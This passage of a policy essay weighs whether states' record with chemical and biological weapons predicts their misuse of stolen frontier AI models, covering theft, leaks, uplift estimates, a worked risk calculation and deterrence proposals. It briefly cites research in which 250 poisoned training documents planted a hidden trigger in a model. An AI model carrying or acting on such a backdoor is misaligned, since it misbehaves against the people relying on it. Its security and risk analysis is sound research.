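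Sudan has a fair complaint about procedure, because the United States announced its verdict without first taking the matter to the OPCW. Other members have since gone through the OPCW and formally asked Sudan for clarification, as its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, confirmed in November 2026. She said she was disappointed that Sudan had not sent enough detail. Sudan also lost its seat on the Executive Council that month. The Leader links this to the allegations, but allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) mentions that Rwanda lost its seat too, so it may have been ordinary rotation.

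On the public evidence, the army probably used chlorine at Al-Jaili. Only samples or access to the site could make this conclusion much more certain, though after two years the chlorine itself will have left few traces.

### Whether small violations wear down the norm

The former investigators told The National that others may copy Sudan if nobody acts. This is plausible, because a commander who sees another army use chlorine and suffer only sanctions will expect a lighter penalty himself. The method allegedly used at Al-Jaili is also the one that Assad's air force used for years, though two armies short of better weapons may have arrived at it independently.

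Mild agents may be a weak point in the norm against chemical weapons. Allison and colleagues expect the public to care little about tear gas in war, because police use it lawfully on civilians. Chlorine, too, is familiar from civilian life. A government can use such substances without causing the outcry that sarin would, and each time it does, the ban on all poisons becomes a little more like a ban on only the worst ones. That would weaken the ban, because part of its strength has always been that it is absolute, which avoids arguments about how much gas is acceptable.

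Richard Price, by contrast, argued about Syria that an outcry over a violation can reinforce the taboo. The OPCW (2025) called for upholding the "global norm" after its second finding in Ukraine, and Russia and Sudan still deny the charges against them. If the norm were collapsing, governments would probably start defending gas as a legitimate weapon, as Germany did in the First World War, or move to deadlier agents. As far as outsiders can tell, neither has happened in Ukraine or Sudan.

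Since 2013, other governments have accused at least four members of the CWC of using chemicals in war: Syria, Russia, Sudan and, in a counter-accusation by Russia, Ukraine. Better phones and laboratories may explain some of these accusations, because a few barrels of chlorine used in a remote part of Sudan might have gone unnoticed in 1990. But the accusations suggest that joining the treaty is no longer a good sign, if it ever was, that a country will avoid small chemical attacks.

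Small attacks do not necessarily lead to massacres. Syria is the only clear case of escalation, from small attacks to Ghouta, and the years of chlorine attacks that followed led to nothing on that scale. Other governments tolerated small attacks both before and after Ghouta, so their tolerance alone cannot explain why only the earlier ones escalated. After Ghouta, however, the United States had shown it might bomb Syria over a large attack.

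## Whether the record carries over to stolen AI models

A company that trains one of the most capable AI models can probably keep the weights from criminals and terrorists, but perhaps not from the best state intelligence services. If only states can steal the weights, how much does that reduce the danger that someone will use the model for mass killing?

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that security which leaves only superpowers able to steal a model removes most of the danger, because other states can deter a superpower. The history of chemical and biological weapons is evidence of how states behave once they have a dangerous capability. It is much less useful for judging who can steal a model, where the copy goes next, and how much the model helps a state that already has laboratories, and the answer also depends on these.

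### Which governments could steal one

The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorts hacking operations into five classes by resources and skill. The first covers amateurs, and the second covers professional hackers who look for easy targets. The third covers crime syndicates and employees who abuse their access. The fourth covers the ordinary operations of leading state services, and the fifth covers the handful of operations those services care about most. An operation in the top class can have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with a state's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications.

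Each class has a matching level of security. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same scheme to AI companies' research methods, which are harder to protect than weights. They think a company could reach the third level, which helps against insiders and organised crime, and still look like a normal company. The fourth and fifth would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on where researchers may travel, and a company might need the government's help to reach them. So a developer could realistically have security that stops criminals but not states.

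Of the governments that have broken the weapons treaties, or been accused of it, Russia is probably the most likely to succeed in stealing an AI model. North Korea's hackers are best known for stealing cryptocurrency, and a well-guarded model may be a harder target. The United States says China had a biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s, and China has a long history of stealing technology. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, traces that history back more than twenty years to the "Titan Rain" attacks on the American government and its defence contractors.

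Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Bashar al-Assad in Syria ordered or allowed the deadliest gas attacks since 1945, but neither had an intelligence service that could have run an operation in RAND's top class. Since 1945, the states most able to steal a model have built chemical or biological weapons in secret, and Russia is blamed for poisoning individuals, but none of them has carried out a confirmed mass-casualty attack with gas or germs. This is a reason to trust the likely thieves more than states in general. Japan is an earlier counterexample, since it was a great power when it spread disease in Chinese cities.

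### Why a taboo on use would not prevent theft

Governments that would never use nerve gas still spy on one another, and hardly any think their own spying is illegitimate. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, remembers some optimism that China might give up hacking for commercial gain around the time Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2015. He now hears "less optimism about any ideological restraint".

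He thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing. The best models now give an advantage in finding security flaws. Anthropic, an American AI company, restricted access to its Mythos model, so a government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. Stolen weights could also help Chinese companies compete.

There are also reasons China might hold back. It blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Its companies have mostly tried to spread free models that are good enough for many uses, rather than do whatever it takes to build the best one. A thief also has to worry that a stolen model contains a hidden trigger, an input that makes it misbehave. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one, and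 Chinese officials presumably know about that research.

Fear of getting caught deters states to some extent. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on sabotage of AI models, argues that attacking American companies can damage a state's diplomatic relations and invite retaliation. But it still rates states as the most likely saboteurs. A government's restraint in using gas is therefore poor evidence that it would refrain from stealing AI models.

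### What is different about a stolen file

If a government used a stolen model to kill people, investigators would have to trace both the theft and the attack. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that the United States usually works out who was behind a major hack, often down to the particular group. Proving this in public is harder, which leaves the culprit some room for denial.

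Tracing the attack back to the model would be harder still. Investigators linked the sarin at Khan Shaykhoun to Syria's stockpile by its impurities, but a weapon made with a model's advice would probably carry no sign of which model was used. This may not matter much, because a government that killed thousands of people with a germ would face the same retaliation whether or not AI had helped. The historical record therefore applies most directly to the decision to attack. It applies less well if the attack looks like a natural outbreak, because states don't retaliate for natural outbreaks.

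Inspections would be nearly useless against stolen AI models. OPCW inspectors could confirm that other countries had destroyed the chemicals Syria declared, but a government could delete a stolen model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Germs are also hard to account for, but making them on a large scale takes tanks and special buildings, which British inspectors recognised at Soviet plants even after the Soviets had cleaned up. Using a stolen model takes much less. RAND lists only two requirements: knowledge of the model's basic design, which a thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. In 2024 it put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

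The owner of a stolen model might not notice the theft, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged, as SecurityWeek points out, whereas a stolen gas shell is missing from its depot. The best chance of detecting the theft is during the copying, because the files run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to spot. If nobody notices then, no threat of punishment can follow. The thief also has a reason to keep quiet, since a victim who found out would change its defences.

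A stolen copy could also leak from the state that stole it. As at Sverdlovsk, a threat of retaliation does little to prevent an accident. Unlike the Sverdlovsk release, a leaked model would kill nobody by itself, but nobody could get it back once people had downloaded it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. An intelligence service would probably guard its copy better than that, since the copy is worth more while few others have it. But it would also want to share the model with military laboratories and contractors, and an employee at any of them could leak it through carelessness or steal it.

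Dangerous know-how does spread from states at war to criminals. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that Mexican cartels' drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and that cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. The rise came before those reports, so they don't show that the training caused it. So far, human skill has spread this way rather than AI, although an AI model is a file and therefore much easier to hand over than a skill.

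The last difference is that a government can control how it uses a model much more precisely than it can control where an epidemic spreads. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argued that states have little use for the most contagious germs because they can't control them. A stolen model is useful for hacking, engineering and ordinary medical research, so a state could gain a great deal from it without using it for mass killing. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, from the American think tank IAPS, focuses mainly on the risk that stolen models would strengthen China's military and economy. Most states that stole a model would probably want similar military and economic benefits.

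The same flexibility could weaken one reason for restraint, which is that a germ weapon is useless if a state can't aim it. If a model helped a state make one it could aim, only the norm and the fear of retaliation would still hold the state back.

### How much a model would help a state

Uplift is how much a tool raises someone's chance of success. It could be small for a state with a large weapons programme. By some estimates, the Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff, including trained microbiologists, who would gain little from a model's explanations of what they already knew.

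But laboratories also make good advice more useful. A government scientist has the equipment and practice to act on an excellent answer, which an amateur may lack. Many state programmes have been small and not very good. Rhodesia's seems to have relied on one scientist, and Iraq's faltered in the 1970s before a second attempt. Governments like those would gain more from a stolen model than the Soviet Union would have, although they would be less able to steal it.

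A model might also let a government run a weapons programme with fewer people. Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet programme mainly from defectors, and a programme with fifty scientists has fewer potential defectors than one with thousands. This is speculation, but AI could make a secret programme harder to discover even if it did not improve the weapons.

There is little public evidence on how much AI models would help states develop chemical or biological weapons, and most of it comes from one company. In its June 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without its safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A thief would have the model without those safeguards. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

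Both statements are Anthropic's judgement of its own product. "Significantly" is not quantified, and "well-resourced" could describe a rich terrorist group as well as a state. The result on CB-2 is also not very reassuring, because weapons that aren't novel, such as sarin and anthrax, can still kill a lot of people.

Anthropic had said something similar about a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, four months earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon become "difficult or impossible" with existing methods. Anyone who puts a state's uplift near zero is therefore guessing, although a failure to rule out such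 help is not evidence that it happens.

The best experimental evidence is about amateurs. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted biological laboratory tasks, some with AI help and others with only the internet. Those with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the ones a thief would want now, and a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about professional scientists, who would start with the skills the novices lacked.

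The uplift from stealing a model also depends on what the thief could get for free. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. The gap has been smaller on some of the skills that matter here. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders.

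If those gaps persist, stealing a model puts China some months ahead of where it would have been anyway. The same is true of terrorists, so a company that keeps its weights secret may delay the danger by only months unless developers stop releasing such capable models openly. A few months can still matter if governments use them to prepare.

### A worked example

The risk from each kind of thief can be calculated as the chance that it steals the model, times the chance that it then tries to use the model for mass killing, times the uplift, which is how much the model raises the attempt's chance of success. This assumes that every successful attack does the same harm. The numbers below are invented.

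For non-state groups, take a 5 per cent chance of theft, a 5 per cent chance of misuse and an uplift of 1:

0.05 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0025

For states, take a 50 per cent chance of theft, a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse and an uplift of 0.2:

0.5 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0001

The total risk is 0.0026, so a company that stops only the non-state groups removes 96 per cent of it, even though a state is ten times as likely to steal the model. If the chance that a state misuses a stolen model is 2 per cent, the state risk rises to 0.002 and the share removed falls to 56 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, the two risks are equal.

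| Figures for states | Risk that comes through states | Share removed by stopping only non-state thieves |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with 0.1% misuse | 0.0001 | 96% |
| 0.6% misuse | 0.0006 | 81% |
| 2% misuse | 0.0020 | 56% |
| 2% misuse and an uplift of 1 | 0.0100 | 20% |
| 0.1% misuse, but a state's attack does ten times the harm | 0.0010 | 71% |
| 0.1% misuse, plus a 10% chance that the state's copy leaks to a non-state group | 0.0026 | 49% |

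The historical record is mainly evidence about how likely a state is to misuse the model, and it isn't enough to distinguish a yearly rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with any confidence. In the earlier illustration, the probability of seeing 150 state-years without a biological attack would be about 86 per cent if the true rate were 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 2 per cent, it would be about 5 per cent, which is low but still too high to rule that rate out. Including Japan as one campaign gave a best estimate of 0.6 per cent.

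Those rates were for states that already had weapons programmes. A state that steals a model to help its software industry may never start one, which is a reason to choose a lower figure. But the old programmes had worse weapons, which is a reason to choose a higher one.

The last row of the table barely depends on whether states are willing to kill. If a state that would never use the model for mass killing has a one in ten chance of letting it leak, and the group that gets it is as dangerous as one that stole it directly, the possibility of a leak adds as much risk as all direct thefts by non-state groups. A leak onto the open internet would probably be worse, because it would reach every such group at once.

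The share of the risk removed by stopping non-state groups can also mislead decisions about what to do next. If the chance of misuse by states is 0.1 per cent, the remaining risk is one in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths if an attack would kill a million people. If the chance is 2 per cent, the remaining risk is one in 500, or 2,000 expected deaths. A company or government deciding whether to pay for protection against states should compare the cost with the remaining expected deaths, whatever share of the original risk they represent.

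More careful estimates of this kind have very wide ranges. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) combines historical cases, interviews and forecasts to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. He concludes that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and planning might raise this chance from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if nobody took precautions, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the second figure. Five experienced forecasters and six experts who reviewed the work gave a median of 0.6 per cent. He leaves out states because their misuse of AI "require[s] separate analysis".

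### Proposals to deter theft

American policy in 2026 has mostly been about another kind of copying, called distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's without getting the original weights. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on a huge scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions and that China rejected the accusation.

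A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) says the draft was aimed at entities in China and Russia. The White House issued a memorandum the day after the committee's vote, but it announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web.

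These penalties could well influence a company that sells abroad and needs American chips. They would have less effect on an intelligence service that steals model weights, because it has no exports to lose. The Russian chemists whom Britain and the EU sanctioned over Navalny's poisoning were in much the same position.

Gekker and colleagues go further and propose a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Experts they consulted put it first in a table of top priorities, though a later heading in the document lists it as tenth. They worry that the most valuable models belong to private companies and that Washington has never said what it would do if a foreign government stole one. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that it would get away with the theft.

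The strategy would have two parts. A detailed, mostly secret policy would guide officials on how to respond to each kind of attack, with options including economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties. A short public statement would warn other governments without committing the United States to an exact response. Gekker and colleagues think researchers could start by working out which responses would be proportionate, which of them American law already allows, and how rivals would interpret them. No US government office is currently responsible for turning this into policy.

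They see two risks. A rigid public promise could force the United States to escalate, similar to the commitment trap Scott Sagan described for nuclear threats. Announcing that certain models are national treasures also shows other governments which models are worth stealing, and may suggest that the owner is worried about its security.

A vague warning about AI theft would also leave gaps like those that Assad's forces exploited in Syria. A spy service could take research notes and leave the weights, or buy a copy of them from a criminal. A precise warning would close some of these gaps but would make a bluff easier to expose.

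Once a government has stolen a model and been punished for it, the penalty for theft also gives it no further reason to avoid using the model for a weapon. Other states would still need to make clear that a biological or chemical attack would bring a far heavier response. The proposal by Gekker and colleagues does not cover this, since its purpose is to protect AI systems.

Denial avoids many of these problems because good security works even if nobody finds out who attempted the theft. A 2025 proposal published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national effort to reach RAND's highest level of security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Lohn suggests that Congress should demand assurances that companies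 can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance and permits. Hendrycks and colleagues think the highest level is not achievable at a bearable cost, but this is disputed.

### Objections from both sides

People who trust states more than terrorists can object that gas is the wrong comparison for a contagious weapon. The chlorine that Assad's air force dropped on a rebel town stayed there, but an engineered epidemic might reach the attacker's own cities within weeks, so a government that has gassed its enemies could still refuse to start one. On this view, anyone judging by Halabja and Ghouta would greatly overestimate the danger that a state would use AI to make a contagious weapon, which is the use people fear most.

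This is a good argument about contagious germs, but it doesn't apply to anthrax, which is not contagious, or to nerve agents. It also depends on the government wanting to protect what it has. Former Soviet weapons scientists thought their weapons were meant largely for use during or after a nuclear war, when there would be much less left to protect. The argument would also be weaker if an epidemic were safer for a state because it kept vaccines for its own people.

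Those who distrust states can object that the record overstates how much restraint they would show with a stolen model. States may have avoided using biological weapons because the weapons were unreliable, and a model could help make them more reliable. A state can also be divided, as Russia was in 1992, when its generals kept parts of the biological programme running against the president's orders. An intelligence service or a military institute would hold the stolen model, and if it let a few dozen people do the work of thousands, a faction could more easily act without the leader's approval.

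This objection has less evidence to support it than the first, because no faction is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack against its leader's wishes, and nobody has shown publicly that a model can solve the main problems of germ weapons. But such evidence would be hard to get in time to be useful.

Sceptics can also point out that a stolen model could be used to kill many people without gas or germs. Lohn mentions "Volt Typhoon", a Chinese hacking campaign that got into critical infrastructure in the United States. Shutting down electricity or water for long enough would kill people in hospitals and homes. No taboo as old or as strong as the one on gas protects power stations, and militaries have bombed them in many wars. The history of chemical and biological weapons is a poor guide to how a state would behave with that kind of attack, and the record of state hacking would be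 a better one.
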